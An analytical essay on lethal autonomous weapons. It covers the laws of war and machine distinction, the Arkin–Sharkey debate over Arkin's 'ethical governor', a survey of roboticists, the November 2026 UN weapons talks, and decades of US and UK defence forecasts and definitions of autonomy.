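How hard it is to distinguish fighters from civilians depends heavily on where the weapon operates. Suppose its software correctly identifies 99% of fighters and misclassifies 1% of civilians as fighters. In a town with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it will pick out about ten of each, so about half of its targets will be unlawful. In a trench system with 990 fighters and 10 civilians, the same software will pick out about 980 fighters and probably no civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts in *Robots and respect* that confining autonomous weapons to narrow domains may make distinction much easier.

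Limiting the type of target also helps. A weapon that fires only at incoming missiles does not have to tell a farmer from a guerrilla. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives at the radar if it is not a friendly one. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey argues that the Harpy fails at distinction because it cannot tell whether the radar is part of an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. But an enemy military radar is probably a lawful target even on a school roof, and the Harpy would have identified it correctly. The Harpy cannot take account of the children in the school, but that is a matter of proportionality and precautions.

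Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least incidental harm. The American military already had software for this, called bugsplat. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where such software might reduce the deaths to fifty by recommending a different bomb. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all when fifty children will die. No agreed scale exists for comparing their lives with a military gain, and the gain may depend on how the local population reacts.

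A narrow system can handle the easy problem. It could also avoid the hard one if a commander made the judgement beforehand, for example that no civilians will be in a certain stretch of sea for the next hour. That judgement becomes less reliable as time passes, so limiting how long the system operates matters as much as limiting where.

The duty to take precautions raises a similar problem. Choosing a smaller bomb is a narrow task, but noticing that something important has changed may not be, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A bus might stop beside the target, or a funeral procession might come round the corner. Engineers could make a weapon abort whenever anything unexpected moves into view, which would require little intelligence. But in a busy place the weapon would rarely attack, and its owners would be tempted to relax the rule.

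### Arkin's case for lawful robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Its sensors may be better than human senses. It can work without fear or anger. It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress do. Arkin says this human tendency may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person. It can also report crimes that soldiers commit in its presence.

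Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

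Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) adopt the same test in *Robots in War*, a US Navy-sponsored paper. They argue that a robot does not have to be morally infallible, only better than humans, which they call an apparently "low standard". They add that programming a robot to comply with the law may be harder than it first seems.

The figures from Iraq support part of Arkin's case. They show that anger and indifference lead to abuse, and a robot would have neither. But they do not measure how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, the error a robot would be most likely to make. To know whether robots would be an improvement, one would have to compare them with soldiers on both abuse and mistaken identity.

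Some of the six advantages do not depend on autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can hold fire without risking a soldier's life, and its camera can record a crime. Autonomy mainly adds speed and removes the influence of a human operator's emotions. Arkin notes that people have misused remotely operated aircraft too, so keeping soldiers out of danger does not prevent every human failing.

Sparrow objects on moral grounds. He argues that Arkin's comparison depends on a controversial and essentially consequentialist framework, which judges actions by their results. If robots killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, a consequentialist would prefer the robots. Someone who thinks that each person has a right not to be killed by a machine would still object to them.

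### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed software to show how a robot might follow the laws of war. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office gave him a three-year grant of $300,000 for a survey of opinion, a design and a prototype. The magazine said it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system.

He called the central component an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the machinery that would carry it out. Before it permits force, it goes through these checks:

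1. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, there must be a military need, and a person must have accepted responsibility.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception system supplies a class p, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ, which has to reach a threshold τ that people set for the mission.
3. No prohibition may apply. The prohibitions cover such things as attacks on hospitals, on cultural property or outside the mission area.
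4. At least one instruction must require the attack, for example an order to engage enemy convoys. If no instruction does, the robot holds fire even though an attack might be legal.
5. The software searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least other harm. It then compares that harm with a limit, which depends on the target's importance on a scale from 1 to 5. For a target at level 1 no incidental harm is allowed, and at level 5 a high level is.

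If a check fails, the governor blocks the attack, and the robot returns to its mission or makes another plan. Operators can override some of the rules, but two people must approve any change to the stored laws of war.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose basic program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In a second test, the aircraft found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

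The tests showed that a program can apply written rules to a description of a scene, but not that a robot could produce the description. In the cemetery test, the governor received statements such as "target is discriminated" and "target in proximity of a cultural landmark", and applied its rules to them. The researchers called it a major assumption that robots would be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle.

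The researchers also invented the weapon data and the limits on incidental harm for the demonstration. The risk to the people in the taxi was acceptable only because the researchers' table allowed a little harm for a target of that importance. The governor therefore solved Sharkey's easy problem but took the answer to the hard one from a table that people had written. This may be adequate if commanders fill in the table for a particular mission and know what to expect there. It is much less convincing for a robot that has to operate for weeks in a city.

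### Sharkey's reply

Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. The first is adequate sensing. He says cameras, lasers and heat sensors may show that something is a human being, but little else. Laboratories had systems that recognised still faces, but he doubts they would work on moving people in battle, and notes that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

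The second is a definition of a civilian. A programmer has to specify a procedure in full detail, and the law doesn't define a civilian precisely enough for that. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and its 1977 protocol defines a civilian as somebody who is not a combatant. The third is common sense, together with an awareness of what is happening on the battlefield. Even a robot that could recognise uniforms would need both in wars where fighters do not wear them.

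The point about definitions is weaker than it was in 2012. Like Dreyfus's argument about skill, it applies best to programs written rule by rule, and a neural network can learn to recognise things that nobody has defined. But training a network to recognise civilians would require correctly labelled examples, and a person's legal status is often not visible. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. To label his picture, somebody would have to know what he was doing there, and a robot that had only the picture would lack that information. A soldier would lack it too, but might be able to ask him.

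Sharkey also criticizes the governor itself, calling it a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems nobody has yet built. He says it could not tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. This is fair, and Arkin's group had said much the same about perception. Sharkey goes too far when he says that the proposal has no inference engine, since the prototype contained a simple program for logical reasoning, although that program could only draw conclusions from the statements it received.

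He is especially critical of the vocabulary. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what a programmer hopes a program will do. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, an article of May 2013 that repeats much of Sharkey's case, gives Arkin's model of guilt as an example. The model is a single number, V_guilt, which rises whenever a person tells the system that it has broken a rule. The rule is

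if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then the robot may not use lethal force.

The robot's "guilt" is a number used to disable its weapons after several mistakes, much as a thermostat switches off the heating. The article suggests that a neutral name such as "weapons disabler" would describe the number equally well, and warns that politicians who hear of robots with guilt and compassion may believe that engineers have nearly solved the moral problem. The mechanism could still be useful without any real guilt, since a weapon that stops firing after several mistakes is better than one that carries on.

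Arkin mostly addresses what should follow from these weaknesses. He lists improving perception, putting the law into a form a machine can use, and making clear who is responsible among the "daunting problems" that remain, and says it is too early to tell whether the work will succeed. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he nevertheless argues that an outright ban would be premature because the technology might eventually save civilians. He wants armed forces to introduce such weapons gradually and under restrictions.

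Arkin and Sharkey largely agree about the robots of their time, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Arkin thinks the possible benefit justifies continued research, while Sharkey thinks nobody should build such weapons by counting on abilities that may never be developed. Sharkey's position is stronger if armies are likely to deploy the weapons before those abilities exist, but roboticists have no special expertise in judging what armies will do.

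Sharkey's and Arkin's technical claims are mostly about timing. Sharkey expected some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. This now looks too cautious, since neural networks learned to label everyday photographs well in the year he wrote. He also suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, which is closer to saying that it is impossible in principle, but he added that as a scientist he could not exclude an unexpected breakthrough. Arkin predicts that robots will ultimately outperform soldiers but gives no date, so failures so far cannot refute the prediction.

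Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that robots cannot, even in principle, distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because this requires understanding human intentions, which "a robot could not do". Anyone who accepts that humans are physical systems has reason to think a machine might one day do this. Sharkey's demand that an accountable human commander make decisions about proportionality rests instead on a moral principle, so better robots would not satisfy it.

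### A fighter who is wounded or gives up

Imagine a ground robot that has correctly identified a man with a rifle as an enemy fighter. He is hit, falls behind a low wall and lets go of the rifle. A few seconds later he raises one arm. It is illegal to shoot him if he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

In Arkin's design, if a fighter has surrendered or is wounded and out of action, the governor classes him as a non-combatant, blocks the attack and signals friendly troops to take him prisoner. A frightened soldier might shoot in case the man had a grenade, but the robot can wait because losing it would cost only money.

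Sharkey would reply that the rule is useless unless something recognises the surrender. When the camera detects an arm, the man may be giving up, asking for help, signalling to a friend or preparing to throw something. An observer has to work out which from what has just happened and what somebody in his position would want. The governor carries out its instruction about prisoners only after a prohibition has blocked the attack, so the perception system must already have identified the man as protected. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, made the same objection in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), saying that, judging by current technology, such weapons cannot understand contextual signals as a human being does.

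Arkin's point about self-sacrifice makes the problem easier than Sharkey suggests. Engineers could program the robot to hold fire whenever a fallen fighter shows any sign that might mean surrender, so it would not need to understand his intentions. It would then spare nearly everyone who was surrendering, along with some who were not. But enemies would soon learn to fake surrender by raising an arm, and the army that owned the robots would have to accept losing some robots and some fights.

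This solution also fails if there is no sign to see. The man may be unconscious with the rifle still in his hands, or hidden from a drone by the roof of a vehicle. A soldier nearby might notice that he has stopped firing or hear him call out. From a distance a soldier might do no better than the robot, which matters if robots are compared with real soldiers, as Arkin proposes. Limiting a weapon to certain kinds of target avoids some of the difficulty, because a missile, for example, cannot surrender. But a weapon that recognises only tanks may still attack crew members who are climbing out with their hands up.

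### The survey of roboticists

Arkin's Army grant also paid for a survey that shows what other roboticists thought about such machines. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports 430 usable replies to an online questionnaire that closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 234 said they had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. Some belonged to more than one group, and the 116 who belonged to none represented the public.

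The questionnaire asked whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot. One set of questions concerned six roles, such as sentry duty and direct combat. Another concerned situations in war and explicitly mentioned taking human life. The percentages of roboticists who agreed or strongly agreed were:

| | Average over roles | Average over situations |
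|---|---|---|
| Human soldier | 86% | 65% |
| Robot under a soldier's control | 74% | 54% |
| Autonomous robot | 53% | 31% |

Acceptance varied with the task. Among all respondents, 85% accepted autonomous robots for reconnaissance but only 30% for crowd control, where a robot would constantly meet civilians.

Respondents were instructed to assume that the robots followed the same rules as soldiers, so these answers are not evidence that roboticists thought robots could obey the law. Even on that assumption, fewer than a third of the roboticists accepted autonomous robots where taking life was at issue. Unless they ignored the instruction, their doubts cannot have been only about the robots' competence.

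Of the roboticists, 53% thought that saving civilian lives would be a significant benefit of military robots, and 69% thought that risking civilian lives was a significant concern. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% must have held both views. It is reasonable to hold both, because a robot could prevent revenge killings and still kill people it misidentified. Two-thirds of the roboticists wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, which is a stricter test than the one Arkin proposes.

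Moshkina and Arkin advertised the survey at robotics conferences, in a robotics magazine and on Arkin's home page, and people chose whether to take part, so the sample was not random. Moshkina and Arkin think the sample of roboticists was the least distorted of the four, but it may still have attracted people with strong views. The survey also predates both modern machine vision and the public campaign for a ban.

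### Too stupid or too capable

Among opponents of autonomous weapons, Sharkey and the Red Cross worry that the machines will not be intelligent enough to recognise people whom the law protects. Others worry about what capable machines would let their owners do. WGCU describes a swarm of cheap drones that somebody could program to kill everyone in a red sweater, or everyone who speaks a certain language.

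Recognising a red sweater is far easier than recognising a surrender. A drone without general intelligence could therefore be good enough at finding people to carry out a massacre and still be too limited to fight lawfully.

But if robots learn to tell civilians from fighters, a ban can no longer be justified by their inability to do so, while the argument that they make killing cheap and easy will grow stronger as they improve. Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, proposes a treaty that does not depend on how well robots perform, based on the rule that "machines shall not decide to kill". He had helped to draft a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that includes Sharkey, but the essay gives only his own view.

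Sharkey also warns that even if every weapon works well by itself, nobody can predict the outcome when two machines with unknown programs meet in battle. An army can test its own robot thoroughly, but not against software that the enemy keeps secret.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol prohibiting some of these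 weapons and regulating others.

Much of the public argument about what machines can and cannot do came from UN officials and the Red Cross. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose workings and effects human beings cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

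Predictability is a different requirement from competence. A landmine predictably explodes when somebody steps on it, but it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A large neural network might distinguish them well on average and still fail in ways nobody can foresee. Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that no single programmer understands all of a program with millions of lines, and that engineers build robots that learn because they cannot specify every response in advance. A strict rule about predictability could therefore exclude some of the more intelligent weapons and permit simpler ones.

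The effects of a weapon also depend on its surroundings. Even if an operator understands exactly how a Harpy works, she may not know which radar it will find or who will be nearby. Limiting where and when such a weapon can operate would make it more predictable without changing its software.

Governments argued mainly about the legal form of the rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States instead suggested taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) adds that Russia prolonged the talks, and that Ukraine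 was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

Other counts of supporters are higher. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, which is more than the convention's 128 members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

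The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni, in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

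Thöni said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. For weapons that attack people, the experts will have to decide how well a machine must recognise a civilian or a surrender, and who should test it. Many countries must already review the legality of new weapons, but according to a document in the ICRC's online casebook, these reviews are internal, depend on good faith and need not be published.

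## What defence ministries have planned for

Armed forces choose equipment ten or twenty years before they expect to use it, so their plans contain forecasts of what machines will be able to do. The dates set in many of those forecasts have now arrived. American planners were very optimistic in 1983, 2000 and 2003, while the scientists who advised them in the 2010s were more cautious. Britain's Ministry of Defence set such a demanding definition of autonomy that no existing weapon could meet it.

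### Strategic Computing

The most ambitious plan was DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983). DARPA wrote that instead of simple guided missiles, the armed forces might launch completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles on long reconnaissance and attack missions. It wanted to begin with three projects: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

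DARPA worried that military computers could not adapt. In a recent war, one side used a radar that tracked aircraft automatically, and the enemy owned the same model. The enemy's planes came over the horizon in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar pointed at the middle of the group, jittered, and lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but engineers took several days to recreate the situation at home, write new software and fly it out to the radars.

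DARPA's answer was the expert system, a program made of rules that describe how a skilled person reasons. DARPA considered the methods for capturing practical knowledge and common sense to be well established. Because the rules were separate from the rest of the program, people could change them quickly when an enemy changed tactics. The radar could have been repaired sooner, but the machine itself would have been no more adaptable, since somebody would still have had to work out what was wrong and write the new rule.

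The land vehicle was to cover up to 50 km of open country on a reconnaissance mission, at speeds up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated from laboratory experiments that navigation would need about 6,500 rules, with the computer applying rules at a rate of 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so they would have to become 70 to 140 times as fast. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional computers managed.

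These estimates assume that the laboratory programs were the right kind and mainly needed to be larger and faster. DARPA saw some danger in this assumption, and chose demanding applications partly to find out whether performance would change unexpectedly at full scale. It also noted that commanders worried about autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, when the rules for using force can change quickly.

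DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years (a later chapter of the plan gives $500 million). The programme became a ten-year, billion-dollar effort, according to *Computer technology*, a review of its history in Issues in Science and Technology.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Martin Marietta built the vehicle, which had eight wheels, a colour camera, a laser scanner and a fibreglass shelter for its computers. On its first public run, it followed a narrow road for just over half a mile and stopped in front of 80 military and academic officials, according to Lockheed Martin, the company's successor. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives DARPA's targets and the vehicle's results.

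| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On road, 1985 | Up to 10 km/h | 3 km/h on average, over 1 km |
| On road, 1986 | Start avoiding fixed obstacles about 100 metres apart | 10 km/h over 4 km; obstacle avoidance came in 1987 |
| On road, 1990 | Up to 80 km/h | Top speed of 20 km/h, in 1987 |
| Off road, 1987 | Up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h |
| Off road, 1989 | Up to 10 km/h | No higher speed reported |

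Even 3 km/h was about a thousand times faster than earlier robots had managed outdoors. The vehicle was about a year behind schedule in 1986. When the project ended in 1989, its top speed on roads was a quarter of the 1990 target.

The off-road figures were better, but they came from tests in favourable conditions. The vehicle could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the team chose routes without smaller ones that could have damaged it. It drove in daylight and dry weather, and completed about 75% of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. The National Research Council warned that such speeds did not show how a vehicle would perform on unknown ground. In the history *Strategic Computing*, Roland (2002) titles one section of his chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

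One limit was the range of the vehicle's laser scanner, which reached 20 metres and produced two images a second. At the 60 km/h in DARPA's plan, a vehicle covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it cannot stop within that distance on rough ground. Another limit was that the software classified obstacles by their shape, so it treated a dense bush as a solid object even though the vehicle could have pushed through it. Ditches were very hard to detect.

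The vehicle also had far less computing power than DARPA had thought necessary. By the end, it could run about 100 million instructions a second, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the estimate for vision alone. Its failure to reach 60 km/h is therefore weak evidence about whether the planned methods would have worked on the planned computers.

A better test came from Carnegie Mellon, where researchers reached the road speed with a different method. The land vehicle found the road by colour, using a formula that engineers had to retune by hand for each road and for changes in the light. ALVINN, a small neural network, learned to steer by watching a person drive, and worked out for itself which features of the picture mattered. By 1991 it was driving at over 80 km/h, a year after DARPA's deadline. So the speed target was not far wrong, but the plan had put its faith in written rules,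 and learning from examples worked better. (A German team had reached 100 km/h on the autobahn even earlier, with a system that did not look for obstacles.)

The project also gave some support to Brooks's ideas about design. For off-road driving, the team connected the route planner closely to the sensors so the vehicle could react quickly. Early papers by Brooks and Arkin influenced this approach. But simple reactions alone did not extend well to complicated goals. Later vehicles combined these reactions with an internal map and a planner, and the National Research Council credits this combination for much of their performance.

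DARPA's target of 60 km/h across open country has proved much harder to reach than its road target. DARPA (2023) reports that robotic vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours in an off-road experiment in the California desert. That is an average of 10 miles an hour (16 km/h), forty years after the plan. The ground had rocks, bushes, ditches and trees that could disable a vehicle, which made it a more realistic test than the carefully chosen routes of 1987, and the average is also a poor guide to the vehicles' top speed.

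### A third of the fleet

In 2000 Congress set two goals in the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*. A third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The committee behind the goals added $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

The armed forces missed both goals by a wide margin. In 2010 American bombers and other long-range strike aircraft still had crews. The X-47B, an experimental jet that might have led to an unmanned strike fleet, first flew in February 2011. In 2015 the Army owned thousands of small robots, mostly for bomb disposal, but its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles all had people inside.

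Unmanned aircraft became common, but not the kind Congress had asked for. In early 2012, the Congressional Research Service counted about 7,500 of them and about 10,800 aircraft with crews, so 41% of the total were unmanned. But more than 5,000 of these were Ravens, small reconnaissance aircraft that soldiers launch by hand.

Congress had asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the goals did not strictly require machine intelligence. The failure in the air is therefore weak evidence about intelligence, because an aircraft has few obstacles to avoid and an autopilot can keep it level between commands. Money, air defences and the preferences of air forces mattered at least as much. On the ground, hills and buildings block radio signals, and a remote driver who sees the picture half a second late will soon hit something. A practical unmanned tank would need to do much of its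 own driving. DARPA had failed to produce that ability in the 1980s and tried to encourage it with its desert races.

Government engineers made a more careful estimate of how long autonomous driving would take to develop. In the early 2000s, NIST's *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving* put the cost of competent driving on roads at $300–400 million. With relevant funding at $15–20 million a year, the work would take about two decades. The engineers thought that with enough money it might take less than a decade and perhaps be finished by 2010.

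Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so two decades was a good guess. The cost estimate was far too low, since Waymo raised about $3 billion from outside investors in 2020 alone. A forecast can be right about timing for the wrong reason, because driverless taxis would surely not have arrived by 2020 if funding had stayed at $20 million a year.

### Robots as the norm by 2025

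Around 2003, a team at the US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas for all the services, wrote a study called *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*. The team suggested that networked autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape* describes the study, drawing on interviews with its leaders.

Gordon Johnson, who led the team, imagined that commanders would give robots broad mission statements and let them cooperate to carry these out within programmed rules. He said robots would not get tired or hungry and would keep advancing under artillery fire. An enemy might have to destroy every robot to stop the force, whereas a human force usually becomes ineffective after losing 35% of its members. He also hoped that fewer American deaths would make the public more willing to support a long war.

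These advantages mostly come from sending machines instead of people, and remotely controlled machines would provide many of them. A robot given a broad mission statement, however, has to interpret it. Johnson named power supply as the greatest obstacle, with some uncertainty about jamming. He said much less about whether a robot would understand its surroundings well enough to follow such an order.

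Johnson gave the example of a machine that could hear a gunshot in a city, locate it to within a metre and fire back in a fraction of a second. He said engineers could already build one. Locating the sound is a narrow task, and sensors that do it exist. But a child could be standing within a metre of the gunman, and the sound alone does not show whether the person firing is an enemy, an ally or a shopkeeper defending his shop. The machine would have no obvious way to determine whether its target was lawful.

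"Might be the norm" is hard to test, especially because the team counted supply vehicles and reconnaissance aircraft as combatants and allowed for different degrees of autonomy. The forecast was wrong on the stricter reading, because no army in 2025 routinely gave robots broad missions and left them to work out the rest. Large numbers of unmanned machines were in use by then, as the team expected, but people steered most of them.

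Johnson also complained of what he called the "can't do" loop. If officers believe a capability is impossible, they do not plan for it or run experiments. Without experiments they cannot tell engineers what to build, and researchers drop the work that might have proved the officers wrong. His warning is fair, since every vehicle failed in DARPA's 2004 race but five finished the next one nineteen months later. But the loop cannot explain every failure. In the 1980s DARPA had a detailed vision, several hundred million dollars and regular demonstrations, and still fell well short of its plan.

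### The cautious advisers

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wrote in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is, because all of them work under somebody's direction. Robin Murphy, the rescue roboticist who had worried about engineers blaming accidents on autonomy, co-chaired the study.

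The board advised the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by their level of autonomy, because an aircraft may fly itself and still need a person to interpret its pictures. It said designers should instead decide what the computer does and what people do for each task and each phase of a mission. The board was cautious about machine intelligence, but it thought armed forces were making too little use of existing autonomy and wanted them to use more. This fits the experience of warehouses, where very limited robots have worked without supervision since the 1950s.

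JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who carry out studies for the US government, addressed general AI in a January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. The group described general AI as a small field, more famous than its size and success warranted, and saw no prospect of machines with human breadth and flexibility in the near future. JASON advised the Pentagon to concentrate on narrower AI, which was improving fast.

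JASON also warned that neural networks lacked qualities that engineers normally demand, such as reliability and verifiability. Nobody knew how to check a network against its specification, as engineers do with ordinary software. JASON thought this could prevent the Pentagon from using neural networks in weapons.

JASON's warning about reliability has proved more accurate than its forecast. Within six years, language models could attempt almost any task that people can put into words, which is much of the breadth that JASON thought was far away. The reliability problem remains, as Toyota found when a trained network sometimes left its simulated robot standing still. JASON's advice on spending was still sensible, because the methods that produced language models came from the kind of AI it recommended, not from the small field that called its subject general AI.

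### The British definition

In March 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which distinguished automated from autonomous systems. An automated system follows rules set in advance, so anyone who knows them can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve what its commander wants, without depending on human control.

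The ministry's doctrine added that complicated machines would often look autonomous, but that a machine should be called automated as long as it was following rules and lacked a human level of understanding of its situation. In effect, this definition required an autonomous machine to have something close to general intelligence.

They did not expect the category to stay empty for long. They reported a consensus that real artificial intelligence was between five and fifteen years away, though some estimates were far later. The fifteen years ended in 2026. Language models would have impressed the writers, but no robot yet understands a battlefield as a soldier does.

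*Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the 2017 doctrine, kept the definition. It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such weapons, as the ministry described them, did not exist and were unlikely in the near future. Ministers could therefore truthfully assure Parliament that Britain would not build autonomous weapons, but this ruled out very little. A drone that flew to a town, picked out armed men by itself and killed them would have counted as automated rather than autonomous, provided that it followed its programming and did not understand its orders.

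The United States had chosen a different test in 2012. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can override. The directive sets no standard for understanding, so a very simple machine can qualify. The two definitions classify several kinds of weapon differently.

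| | US definition | British definition, 2011 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot chooses and fires at each target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Autonomous, with human supervision | Automated |
| Harpy, which searches for radars and dives at them | Autonomous | Automated |
| Imaginary robot that understands orders like a soldier but must ask before it fires | Not an autonomous weapon | Autonomous |

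The last row shows that the British test differed from the American one in more than strictness. The American definition is about who decides to attack, and the British one is about how well the machine understands its mission. The American question is usually more useful to a lawyer or a commander, because a machine can make the decision to attack very badly.

The British definition usefully discouraged people from imagining a mind in every machine that moved by itself, a danger that Sharkey, a critic of the doctrine, has often warned about. It also reminded commanders that a machine following rules cannot work out what they would have wanted. But both warnings could have appeared elsewhere in the doctrine.

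The House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the definition in April 2018, in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee found it clearly out of step with those of most other governments, and argued that it limited Britain's part in international talks and made an agreed definition harder to reach. A British delegate could say that autonomous weapons did not exist, and an American could say that they did, even if both were describing the same gun. The committee asked the government to bring in military and AI experts and agree a new definition within eight months.

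The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition. Four years later, the ministry replaced the test without adopting a new one. Its policy statement on military AI, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As in the American policy, whether the rule covers a weapon now depends on what the weapon does rather than on how much it understands.

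How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the case. An officer may only need to switch on and watch a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, while in a town a person might have to approve every shot. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the ministry has broken its own rule. A second Lords committee, in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government again declined.

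The American policy is flexible too. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its main requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most new kinds need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and must pass realistic tests. Some weapons are exempt from the approvals, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

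Careless wording can also mislead the people who use the machines. National Defense University's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* gives two examples. If officers call a system autonomous when it depends on a remote operator, they may expect it to keep working after the enemy jams the radio. If they call it remotely operated when it can choose targets, they may not realise it could attack without them.

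### New plans for general intelligence

By the end of 2025, Congress no longer shared JASON's view that general AI could wait. In the defence act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study systems more advanced than any in use, including general AI, as well as what rival countries are doing and how people would stay in control. It must report in early 2027. Preparing for systems that may never arrive is a much smaller commitment than Strategic Computing, for which DARPA in 1983 set target speeds and dates for machines that its contractors did not yet know how to build.

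In guidelines published in November 2023, China's industry ministry called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and a reliable supply chain by 2027. In its annual work report in March 2025, the government listed embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a body, among the industries of the future. Chinese companies met the production target by shipping thousands of humanoids in 2025, although many went to research and entertainment.

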